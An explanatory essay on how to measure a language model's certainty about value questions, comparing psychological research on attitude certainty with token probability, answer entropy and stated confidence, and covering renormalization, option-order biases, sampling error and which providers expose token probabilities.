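# Token probability, answer entropy and stated confidence as measures of how certain a language model is about its values

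## Attitude certainty in people and its three proposed counterparts in language models

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Chat assistants built on them answer questions about right and wrong as readily as questions about chemistry. Suppose a user writes that her father has died, pastes in his hospital notes, and asks whether he would have lived if she had taken him to a doctor sooner. The notes suggest that he would. Should the assistant tell her a comforting lie? This is a value question, meaning that it asks what is right, good or preferable and has no agreed correct answer against which to score the reply. If a model answers "no", we learn its position but not how certain it is, and it isn't obvious what "certain" should mean for a language model.

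*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) defines an attitude as an overall evaluation of something. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of that evaluation. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, and they care about it because people seem to keep the attitudes they are sure of for longer and act on them more. Researchers who work on language models have three candidate counterparts: the probability a model gives to its answer, the spread of its answers when someone repeats the question, and the confidence it reports when asked. Whether any of these is linked to persistence and action in models, as certainty seems to be in people, is an empirical question. Answering it requires some familiarity with the human findings, which are more complicated than the usual one-line summary suggests.

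### What certainty is, and what it is not

The certainty of an attitude is distinct from its direction, extremity and importance. A nurse and a student who both oppose comforting lies have attitudes with the same direction. If the student calls such a lie a betrayal and the nurse calls it a small wrong, the student's attitude is more extreme. But the nurse is more certain if she has thought about such cases for twenty years and is sure of her view, while the student would admit to having made his up on the spot. Importance is how much a person cares about the matter, and people can be quite sure of an opinion on something they care nothing about.

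Psychologists usually measure certainty by asking people how certain they are. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, surveyed 477 adults in the UK about protective behaviours against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering in public. They measured certainty by asking how certain people were about what they thought and felt about each behaviour, and importance by asking how important it was to them and how deeply they cared. Certainty correlated with importance at about .6, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and with how favourable the attitude was at about .5. These are separate concepts, but their scores overlap a good deal, so a study that measures only certainty will probably pick up some importance and favourability too.

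People's certainty can also change while their attitude stays the same. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had 2,159 participants judge two each. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw information about how the forum had judged (or, in the control group, did an unrelated task), and then gave both again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the verdict flipped, or if the verdict held and confidence fell. In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, compared with 15.9% among people who learned how divided the forum was. Recording only verdicts would have missed the cases where confidence fell but the verdict held.

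The same experiment also shows a weakness of asking people how confident they are. In more than half of the judgments, people initially chose the highest point on the four-point confidence scale, which does not distinguish being sure from being very sure.

### Clarity and correctness

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, split attitude certainty into clarity, the sense that you know what your attitude is, and correctness, the sense that it is the right attitude to hold. The grieving daughter's brother might know that he is against lying to her, because he has felt that way every time the subject came up, and still wonder whether he is right.

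Petrocelli and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, they used factor analysis, which identifies questionnaire items that rise and fall together, and found that clarity and correctness were separate constructs. They then showed that the two have different causes. Having people express the same attitude repeatedly affected clarity, while feedback on how much other people agreed affected correctness. In the last experiment, they exposed people to a message arguing against their attitude and found that clarity and correctness each independently increased resistance to it.

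The distinction between clarity and correctness matters more than usual for attitudes that rest on values. In *Values and attitude certainty*, Blankenship, Kane and Machacek (2022) found over three studies that seeing an attitude as based in important values increases people's clarity about it but not their sense that it is correct. In the studies reported in *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, people who thought theirs was the right attitude to have were more inclined to send competitive messages to someone who disagreed, while clarity did not predict this.

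The distinction between clarity and correctness also applies to models, where it limits what a given number could measure. If a model gives the same answer to the comforting-lie question a hundred times in a row, that shows at most something like clarity, meaning that there is a settled answer. It is not evidence that the model in any sense rates the answer as right. A request for stated confidence could measure either clarity or correctness, depending on whether the researcher asks "how sure are you that this is your view?" or "how sure are you that this view is correct?" The difference matters on value questions but hardly matters on factual ones, where believing something already means taking it to be correct.

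### Whether certain attitudes guide behaviour better

*On the predictive validity of attitudes* (Fazio and Zanna, 1978) reports early experiments on whether people act more consistently with attitudes they hold confidently, using attitudes toward puzzles. Participants who had formed their attitudes through direct experience were more confident in them, and later acted more consistently with them, than participants who had formed theirs indirectly. But experience might have caused both the confidence and the consistency. So in a second experiment, Fazio and Zanna led people to believe that they held their attitudes with high or low confidence, regardless of how they had formed them. Those who believed they were confident acted more consistently with their attitudes.

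*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, a later compilation by Glasman and Albarracín (2006), reports the effect sizes. For people with direct experience, attitude and behaviour correlated at .68 under high confidence and .49 under low. For people with indirect experience, the correlations were .51 and .37. As expected, the correlation was higher under high confidence in both cases, but the groups had only 10 to 22 members, so these figures are very rough.

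Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, covered 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They included only studies in which people met something unfamiliar, reported an attitude toward it, and later had a chance to act, so that old habits could not be the source of both the attitude and the action. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was .52, which is high for this field, possibly partly because the studies used new objects and mostly took place in laboratories. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, had found .38 across 88 studies. Conner and Norman, summarizing several meta-analyses, reported .30 across 426 studies, and .14 after controlling for past behaviour.

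On confidence, Glasman and Albarracín conclude in their abstract that confident attitudes predicted behaviour best. Their analyses are more mixed than that:

- Dividing studies at the median level of reported confidence gave average correlations of .59 for the more confident half and .52 for the less confident, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- Comparing conditions inside the same research report, which removes many differences of method between laboratories, gave a clear result. The more confident a condition's participants were on average, the more closely their behaviour followed their attitudes (r = .44).
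- When they repeated the within-report comparison using exact effect sizes for individual studies, confidence again fell short of significance.

Only 39 of the 128 conditions reported confidence, so some of this variation is probably due to a lack of data. Glasman and Albarracín's more useful finding came from a path analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect runs through another. They found that confidence worked through stability. Confident people's attitudes changed less between the questionnaire and the moment of action, and attitudes that had not changed predicted the action better. They suggest that a person who doubts an attitude tends to form it again when acting, using whatever information is available at that moment.

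Kraus reported relatively large effects for certainty and four other features of attitudes, but most such results come from looking at each feature alone. Conner and colleagues studied eight features together and measured behaviour a month later. On its own, certainty had the effect the older literature would predict, with the coefficient linking attitude to full compliance rising from 0.25 at low certainty to 0.55 at high certainty. With all eight features in the model, certainty's effect on that link fell from 0.143 to 0.035 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while importance kept its effect. Certainty still predicted whether the attitude itself would be stable over the month.

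This was one study of self-reported behaviour, at a time when nearly half of all answers were at the maximum for compliance. I would still take it seriously as a warning, because certainty and importance overlap a lot and most earlier studies had no way to separate them. Definitions do not do much to separate them either. As Conner and colleagues note, Tormala and Rucker's 2018 review includes in its definition of certainty the conviction with which a person holds an attitude, and conviction sounds rather close to caring. So far, there is better evidence that attitudes held with certainty last than that certainty by itself makes people act on them.

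### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At $T = 1$ the logits are unchanged; a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The software then samples, which means it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. As a result, the same model can answer "no" to a question on one run and "yes"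 on the next. Researchers do not always control the temperature. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked yes/no questions such as whether the model personally values promoting green energy, and left the temperature at the provider's default.

Suppose a researcher asks a model the comforting-lie question and requests a one-word answer. At temperature 1, the logit for "No" exceeds the logit for "Yes" by 1.39. This difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Since $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "No". If we ignore all other tokens, "No" has a probability of 0.80 and "Yes" 0.20.

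Training sets the parameters that produce a model's logits, in two broad stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting text predictor might well continue the daughter's message with more of her message, or with a stranger's reply. In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, judgments about which of several replies is better, and requests that it should decline. The model may well then respond to a value question with a refusal, or with a neutral answer such as "it depends". Because post-training changes the parameters that produce the logits, it can also change the numbers that researchers hope to use to measure certainty.

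### Three measures

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the piece of text that expresses its answer. In the example, this is 0.80 for "No".

Answer entropy is a number for how widely the model's answers spread when a researcher asks the same question many times. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

in units called bits. For the example this gives $-(0.80 \log_2 0.80 + 0.20 \log_2 0.20)$, or 0.72 bits. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same, and for two possible answers it can go no higher than 1 bit, when each is equally likely. A figure of 0.72 may look high for a model that says "no" four times out of five, but entropy climbs quickly as soon as a second answer turns up at all. At a probability of 0.95 it is already 0.29.

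Verbalized confidence is the certainty the model reports when asked, either in words ("fairly sure") or as a number. The softmax formula doesn't force this report to match the 0.80. The model produces "I am 95% confident" one token at a time, like any other text.

Psychologists also distinguish between asking people about an attitude and measuring how it operates. Conner and colleagues call the self-reports meta-judgmental measures and the others operative measures. A standard operative measure, which *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* also describes, is how fast a person responds. But psychologists treat response speed as a sign of accessibility, meaning how easily the attitude comes to mind, which they distinguish from certainty. Of the three model measures, then, only stated confidence has the same form as the usual human measure of certainty, which is self-report. Token probability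 seems to loosely resemble accessibility, and answer entropy stability, though asking a model the same question afresh a hundred times is very different from asking a person again after a month. Glasman and Albarracín found almost no association between accessibility and stability in people (r = .06). I see no strong reason to expect the model measures to agree just because all three are called confidence.

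Token probability and answer entropy also cannot distinguish a firm view that a question is evenly balanced from the lack of a settled view. Someone who has thought for years about lying to the bereaved might be certain that the considerations on each side are equal, and so might choose at random if forced to answer. A model that assigns 0.50 to "Yes" and 0.50 to "No" might be in the equivalent position, or it might have no settled view. In people, a separate question about certainty can distinguish the two cases.

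In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) apply the human concepts to language models. They cite the distinction between clarity and correctness and ask whether having a model state its confidence affects how well it resists persuasion. After each persuasive message, they asked a separate yes/no question and measured the model's position by the probability of the first token. They used this measure instead of the model's reply to the persuader because a model can reject an argument in its reply while its answer to the yes/no question shifts. Two of their three question sets, on general facts and medicine, have correct answers. The third, on recognizing hateful language, is closer to a value judgment.

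### What a counterpart of certainty should do

Conner and Norman follow an older definition on which strong attitudes are durable, meaning they persist over time and under persuasion, and have impact, meaning they affect how people think and what they do. This suggests two tests of whether a model measure behaves like certainty, one for durability and one for impact.

One counterpart is resistance, which means that answers that score as certain should be harder to change by rewording the question or arguing with the model. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to opposing the comforting lie and 0.60 to opposing some other small deception, the same kind of plea should overturn the second answer more often.

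The other is enactment. A model's stated value is what it endorses when asked directly, and its enacted choice is what it does or picks in a concrete situation where that value is at stake. Stated values that score as certain should match enacted choices more often. A model that was surer of its "no" should more reliably avoid the lie when it has the daughter's message and the hospital notes in front of it.

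In language models, training probably causes a problem similar to the one importance causes in the human studies. Developers may have trained a model heavily on honesty, both in what it says about lying and in how it treats users. Its answers about lying would then score as certain and its conduct would match them, even though the certainty and the match were unrelated. A good test would compare questions that had received similar amounts of such training, but outsiders can rarely check how much each received.

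Resistance also depends partly on arithmetic, at least for token probability. A new argument has to lower the log-odds by 1.39 to bring an answer at 0.80 down to even odds, and by 4.60 for an answer at 0.99. If every argument lowered the log-odds by the same amount, high-probability answers would survive more often for that reason alone. This arithmetic doesn't carry over to enactment, because the one-word answer and the reply to the daughter come from different prompts, and the softmax formula doesn't tie the probabilities in one to those in the other.

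## How certainty is read from the probability of an answer

In the one-word example, "No" had a probability of 0.80 only because the calculation ignored every token except "Yes" and "No". Real models also assign some probability to thousands of other first tokens, such as "I" or "It". How a researcher handles this remaining probability, and how they word and order the options, can change the certainty score a lot.

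### From a prompt to a score

Researchers usually give each possible answer a short label. For the daughter's case, the prompt might end with "A. Yes, tell the comforting lie. B. No, tell her the truth. Answer with one letter." They then run the model on this prompt and read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of its response.

Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.12 and "B" 0.48. The other 0.40 is on tokens that aren't labels. The researcher discards it and renormalizes, which means dividing each label's probability by the total for all the labels:

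$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{0.48}{0.12 + 0.48} = 0.80$$

The certainty score can then be the top probability (0.80), the log-odds (1.39) or the entropy (0.72 bits). Renormalizing doesn't affect the log-odds, because it divides both probabilities by the same number. With two options, all three scores rank questions by certainty in the same order, but with more options the rankings can differ. On a rating scale, entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are, so a model split evenly between 4 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 0 and 5. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which reads moral ratings from 0 to 5 off the next-token probabilities, uses the variance of the ratings, which is higher for the split between 0 and 5.

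One label can also correspond to several tokens, since most models have separate tokens for "B" with and without a space in front. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants. An option with two variants at 0.25 each then totals 0.50 and ranks above an option whose only variant has 0.40, even though a model that always wrote its most likely token would write the second option.

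### What renormalizing hides

Now compare the model above with a second one that puts a thousandth as much probability on each label.

| | "A" (yes) | "B" (no) | All other tokens | "B" after renormalizing | Log-odds | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.72 bits |
| Second model | 0.00012 | 0.00048 | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.72 bits |

The second model will almost certainly write something other than a label, perhaps "I'm so sorry for your loss", but its renormalized scores are the same as the first model's. Only the option mass, the labels' total probability before renormalizing, distinguishes the two models. It is 0.60 for the first and 0.0006 for the second.

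Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked a language model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, the small open model Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A", because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but renormalizing their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

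Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked readers' successes no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", which made a number the natural next token. The score rose to 0.62, and the median option mass rose above one half on all nine models they tested.

Option mass also varies widely between models given the same simple task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probability that a model asked to choose a number would give a valid one. This probability ranged from 0.002 to nearly 1, except for one model where it was below 0.0001.

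A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues looked at a software library that estimates a model's confidence in its own answers from the probability of the token "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the Qwen3 models, yet rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 separated right answers from wrong ones quite well (0.86). They could check this only because trivia questions have correct answers. No such check exists for value questions, so researchers should report the option mass and read what the model goes on to write.

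### Answers longer than one token

Instead of using labels, a researcher can score the text of each answer. The probability of a whole answer, or sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies this approach to a values survey, scoring the text of every possible answer and renormalizing over the set.

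Longer answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities, since each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Length normalization compensates by averaging the log-probability over the answer's $n$ tokens, which is equivalent to taking the $n$th root of the product. This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose "Be honest" takes two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and "Tell a small kind lie" takes five with a probability of 0.7 each. The sequence probabilities are 0.25 and 0.17, so honesty gets 0.60 after renormalizing over the two answers. Length normalization changes the scores to 0.5 and 0.7, so the lie gets 0.58. The sequence probability measures how likely the model is to write exactly those words, but the length-normalized score is not the probability of any event.

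One answer can also be the beginning of another that expresses a different view, as "No" is of "No, unless she asks directly". *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* handles the same problem with numbers, where "1" is the beginning of "12", by multiplying the number's probability by the probability that the next token is not another digit. A single view can also be worded in many ways. "Be honest" and "Tell her the truth" split the probability between them, so a score for either one understates the model's support for honesty. Labels avoid both problems, which is probably why most researchers use them despite their faults.

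### Swapping the order of the options

Models often favour a particular label or position regardless of the content of the options. The simplest check is to ask the question again with the options swapped.

Suppose the model gives "tell her the truth" a probability of 0.90 when it is option A and 0.40 when it is option B. A researcher who used only the first order would conclude that the model is nearly certain, while one who used only the second would conclude that it leans slightly toward lying. The average of 0.65 is a fairer estimate of the preference, and the difference of 0.50 measures how strongly the model favors whichever option is listed first. *BayesBench* (2026) uses this kind of average to measure a model's verdicts on whether a person was in the wrong.

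Log-odds separate the two influences more cleanly. The two orders give log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. If the preference and the pull simply add, the preference is half the sum (0.90) and the pull is half the difference (1.30), so the pull is stronger here. A log-odds of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.71. This is a bit higher than the average of the two probabilities because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

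For the same reason, a model can have the habit even when the two orders give similar probabilities. If the preference alone has a log-odds of 4.60 (a probability of 0.99), the same pull of 1.30 would give 0.997 in one order and 0.964 in the other, a difference few researchers would notice. Order effects are most visible on questions where the model is nearly undecided.

Swapping the options also doesn't show whether the model favours the letter A or the first position, because A comes first both times. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the letters and the positions independently.

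### Word, position and verdict in yes/no questions

Even more influences affect answers to yes/no questions. A model may favor or avoid "yes" because of the word itself, because it is usually the first option, or because it signals agreement with whatever the question proposes. If a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve of telling the lie?" and "Do you oppose telling the lie?", any of these could be the reason.

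Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated biases toward words, positions and verdicts using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and 1.35 million trials. Huang estimated the probabilities from sampled answers rather than from token probabilities, but the logic is the same. Switching between "approve" and "oppose", and separately between listing "yes" first and "no" first, distinguishes a bias toward a word from a bias toward a position. Huang then replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. Huang calls any bias that remains after balancing labels and positions "verdict attachment", a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes.

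Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest apparent bias, a pull of 0.91 toward "no" on the same scale as the 0.50 pull in the example above. The word accounted for 0.70 of this and the position for 0.21, with almost no verdict attachment. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only 0.08 but a verdict attachment of 0.42, the highest in the study. A test restricted to "yes" and "no" misses this because "yes" always carries the affirmative verdict, so a pull toward affirming and a pull toward the word "no" could cancel out. Written reasoning before the answer weakened some of these pulls and did not change others.

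The models' underlying judgments were much steadier than their yes/no answers. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numeric scales and, separately, state a decision in their own words, which another model then classified. For a typical model, the results of these two methods correlated at 0.87 across the dilemmas. Each comparison uses at most 18 familiar dilemmas, so the exact sizes of the effects may differ for other questions.

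Huang's model of these answers is also useful for thinking about certainty:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities, $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by its ratings, $m$ is the bias from the question's form, and $s$ is how gradually the answer shifts as the stance changes. A small $s$ means even a slight preference produces a nearly unanimous answer. Every trial used a temperature of 1, yet $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so $s$ doesn't depend on temperature alone.

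A probability of 0.80 is therefore ambiguous even after a researcher has removed every bias. It could come from a clear preference in a model with a large $s$ or a slight preference in a model with a small $s$. In the terms used to describe people's attitudes, the first model's attitude is more extreme, so token probability mixes extremity with something closer to decisiveness.

### Whether the first token matches the written answer

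The label procedure relies on the most probable label matching the answer the model would give if it were allowed to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six chat models. They used 414 survey questions about public issues, shuffled each question's options ten times, and trained a classifier to identify which option the model chose in each written reply. The most probable label differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with correct answers, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% to 51.4% across the six models.

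Refusals explained part of the mismatch on the survey questions, but much of it remained among the other replies. Some replies opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure" rather than a label. The prompt's example could also distort the label probabilities. When the prompt gave "Answer: C" as an example of the format, the largest Llama 2 model's most likely label was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter.

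The mismatch affects certainty as well as the answer. Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's chosen options over the ten shuffles. With the loosest instruction, the smallest Llama 2 model looked unsettled when they took the most likely label (an entropy of 1.19) but fairly consistent when they took the written answer (0.41). All six models except Mixtral were more consistent in their written answers.

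Later work has partly explained and partly fixed this. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a valid label can mislead, because "A" might be the start of "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to start the model's reply with fixed words that lead into a label, which also worked for the reader forecasts. This raised average accuracy for all eight models tested, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points, but on a benchmark of moral decisions one model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. On value questions, fixed opening words also prevent the model from beginning with a refusal or a qualification, so the result describes what it would choose if it had to choose.

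In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models descriptions of people and had them predict how those people would answer political surveys. The answer options appeared in two orders, with or without letter labels. For the largest models, agreement across these formats was only 0.27 when answers were taken from first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply with fixed words raised agreement to 0.32, and restricting the model's vocabulary to the permitted options raised it to 0.53. Agreement reached 0.76 when the model wrote freely and its reply was then classified.

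Current models do much better on plainly worded questions. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, up to 105 moral stories in six languages and told them to begin their answers with "yes" or "no". On plainly worded questions, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies, though some of these were probably misclassified by the model that labelled the sentences. On negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the rate was 31.3%. An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer either "yes" or "no" to "Do you not agree?", and languages differ in which answer is normal.

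These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Wang and colleagues compared the most likely label with the written reply, while Huang, Lu and Cai compared the first word of a reply with the rest of it. But the newer result does suggest that when a plain question comes with an explicit instruction about the first word, that word now usually fits the rest of the reply. The answering habits remain, since plain questions still produced a lean toward "no" in every model and language.

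### Confidence in trolley problems

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, applied the procedure to 32 open models and 9,000 versions of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The versions covered nine moral dimensions, such as more lives against fewer, young against old, and action against inaction. They began each reply with the word "Case" and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". These summed to 0.984 on average, so renormalizing discarded little. They defined confidence as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred case. Confidence is 0 for an even split, 0.36 when $p$ is 0.80, and 1 for complete certainty.

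They also divided uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The total entropy is the entropy of the model's average probabilities over all scenarios. The conditional entropy is the average of the entropies for each scenario. The difference between them is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the scenario.

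A model that gives each of the two cases a probability of 0.50 in every scenario is never sure of its answer. Its total entropy is 1 bit, all of it conditional entropy. A model that is completely sure of case 1 in half the scenarios and of case 2 in the other half also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is mutual information. Conditional entropy is therefore the relevant part for measuring certainty about individual questions.

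The same arithmetic applies to the two orders of the comforting-lie question. Averaging the probabilities, 0.90 and 0.40, gives 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.93 bits. Averaging their entropies gives 0.72 bits. The difference of 0.21 bits comes from the order of the options, and a researcher who averaged the entropies would leave it out.

The main descriptive finding is that confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were not, whatever the dilemma was about. In the human data Kwon and colleagues used for comparison, people strongly preferred saving more lives but were split between action and inaction, while most models had similar confidence on both. This pattern counts against using raw token probability to measure attitude certainty, because certainty should depend on the attitude. If one model gives an answer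 a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.70, the gap may be a general difference between the models, so it is safer to compare one model's probabilities across questions.

Kwon and colleagues then applied dropout, switching off random parts of the models' attention layers while the models answered. Most models' choices moved closer to human preferences, which the researchers attribute to reduced overconfidence. But total entropy and mutual information rose while conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were about as certain about each scenario as before. If the two groups were equally likely to appear as case 1 or case 2, a weaker tendency to choose one case number could also raise total entropy and mutual information. The experiment is better evidence that dropout changes which choices models make than that greater uncertainty improves those choices.

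### Certainty about a word and certainty about a claim

Even an unbiased token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, which can differ sharply from the probability the question is about. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance events, such as a coin flip or a die roll, and asked for only the result. They sampled each prompt five times and averaged the token probabilities.

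When asked to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0. The entropy was at most 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. For a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die, far from the correct one in six. Every answer was a possible outcome, and both models could describe the right probabilities in conversation. So a probability of 1.0 on "heads" measures how likely the model is to write that word when asked to flip a coin, and doesn't indicate that it treats heads as certain.

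The same gap can appear with value questions. Someone who is 70% sure that lying to the daughter would be wrong, and must answer in one word, will say "no" every time. A model could likewise give "No" a probability of 0.99 because that is the standard reply to questions about lying, but answer with much more doubt when asked "How likely is it that this lie would be wrong?" So a high token probability, like the same answer given a hundred times in a row, is at best evidence of clarity, not of correctness.

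### Which providers expose token probabilities

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the probability of every token. Commercial providers give much less access to these probabilities, and the access varies between models.

- **OpenAI** returns at most the 20 likeliest tokens, and only for some models. Developers on its forum report in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that reasoning models since o1-preview, including the original GPT-5, return none. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returns them with reasoning turned off, but the same request fails on GPT-5.4-mini. Another developer found in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list came back empty when the request forced the answer into a fixed data format.
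- **Google** is also inconsistent. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models in the title.
- **Anthropic** accepts requests in OpenAI's format but ignores the field that asks for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide.
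- **DeepSeek** returns the top 20. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the researchers found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash put all the probability on one token at a temperature of 0, so they had to use a temperature of 1 to recover the real distribution.

A further problem is that a list of 20 tokens can leave out one of the labels. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.60, "A" is missing, and the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.002. *MoVa* (2025), which uses models to label texts by the morals and values they express, would give "B" a probability of 1.0, making the log-odds infinite. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gives a missing option the lowest probability on the list, which here would put "B" at 0.997 and the log-odds at 5.70. If no label appears, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) treats every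 option as equally likely, so a model that was about to write something else gets the same score as one that gave every option the same probability.

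## How much repeated answers vary, and what temperature does to them

When a provider returns no token probabilities, a researcher can still ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. Counting also works when a model writes a paragraph, or several pages of reasoning, before it takes a side. The drawbacks are that the result has sampling error and depends on the temperature.

### Turning replies into an entropy

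The researcher asks the question $M$ times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. They then sort the replies by meaning and calculate each category's share:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[g(s_i)=k]$$

$s_i$ is the $i$th reply, $g$ is whatever method assigns a reply to a category, and $\hat p_k$ is the share of replies in category $k$. These shares replace the probabilities in the entropy formula.

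Suppose a model gives ten replies to the comforting-lie question. Eight advise telling the truth and two advise the lie, and no two replies use the same words. If a researcher counts each distinct text as a separate answer, the entropy is 3.32 bits. Grouping the replies by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The higher figure mostly measures differences in wording.

Researchers sort the answers with fixed rules, clustering algorithms or another language model, and sorting mistakes add entropy. If a model always advises telling the truth but the sorter misclassifies 2% of its replies as advising a lie, the measured entropy is 0.14 bits instead of zero.

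### Too few replies make a model look certain

Suppose a model advises telling the truth with probability 0.9, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.47 bits. The chance that fifteen replies all advise telling the truth is $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$. A researcher who collected fifteen replies would therefore record an entropy of zero about one time in five.

| Replies | Chance that all agree | Average estimated entropy (true value 0.47) |
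|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.32 bits |
| 10 | 35% | 0.38 bits |
| 15 | 21% | 0.41 bits |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.45 bits |

The estimates are too low on average because getting too few dissenting replies lowers them more than getting too many raises them. When one dissenter is expected in ten replies, for example, getting none lowers the estimate from 0.47 bits to 0, but getting two raises it only to 0.72. A standard correction adds $(K-1)/(2M \ln 2)$ bits, where $M$ is the number of replies and $K$ is the number of different answers among them. It adds nothing when all the replies agree, which is when the estimate most needs correcting.

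A score of zero is better treated as setting an upper limit on the true entropy. At the usual 5% significance level, fifteen identical replies only rule out a probability below 0.82 for that answer, so the true entropy could be as high as 0.68 bits. Ruling out probabilities below 0.9 takes 29 identical replies. Small samples also produce many ties, since five replies with two possible answers can only score 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Ties make it hard to rank questions by certainty or to test whether entropy predicts which verdicts will change.

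### The MoralChoice survey

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) introduced this method for moral questions. Its survey, MoralChoice, contains 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and a majority of three annotators had to agree that it was. The other 680 have no clearly better action, as in the choice of whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

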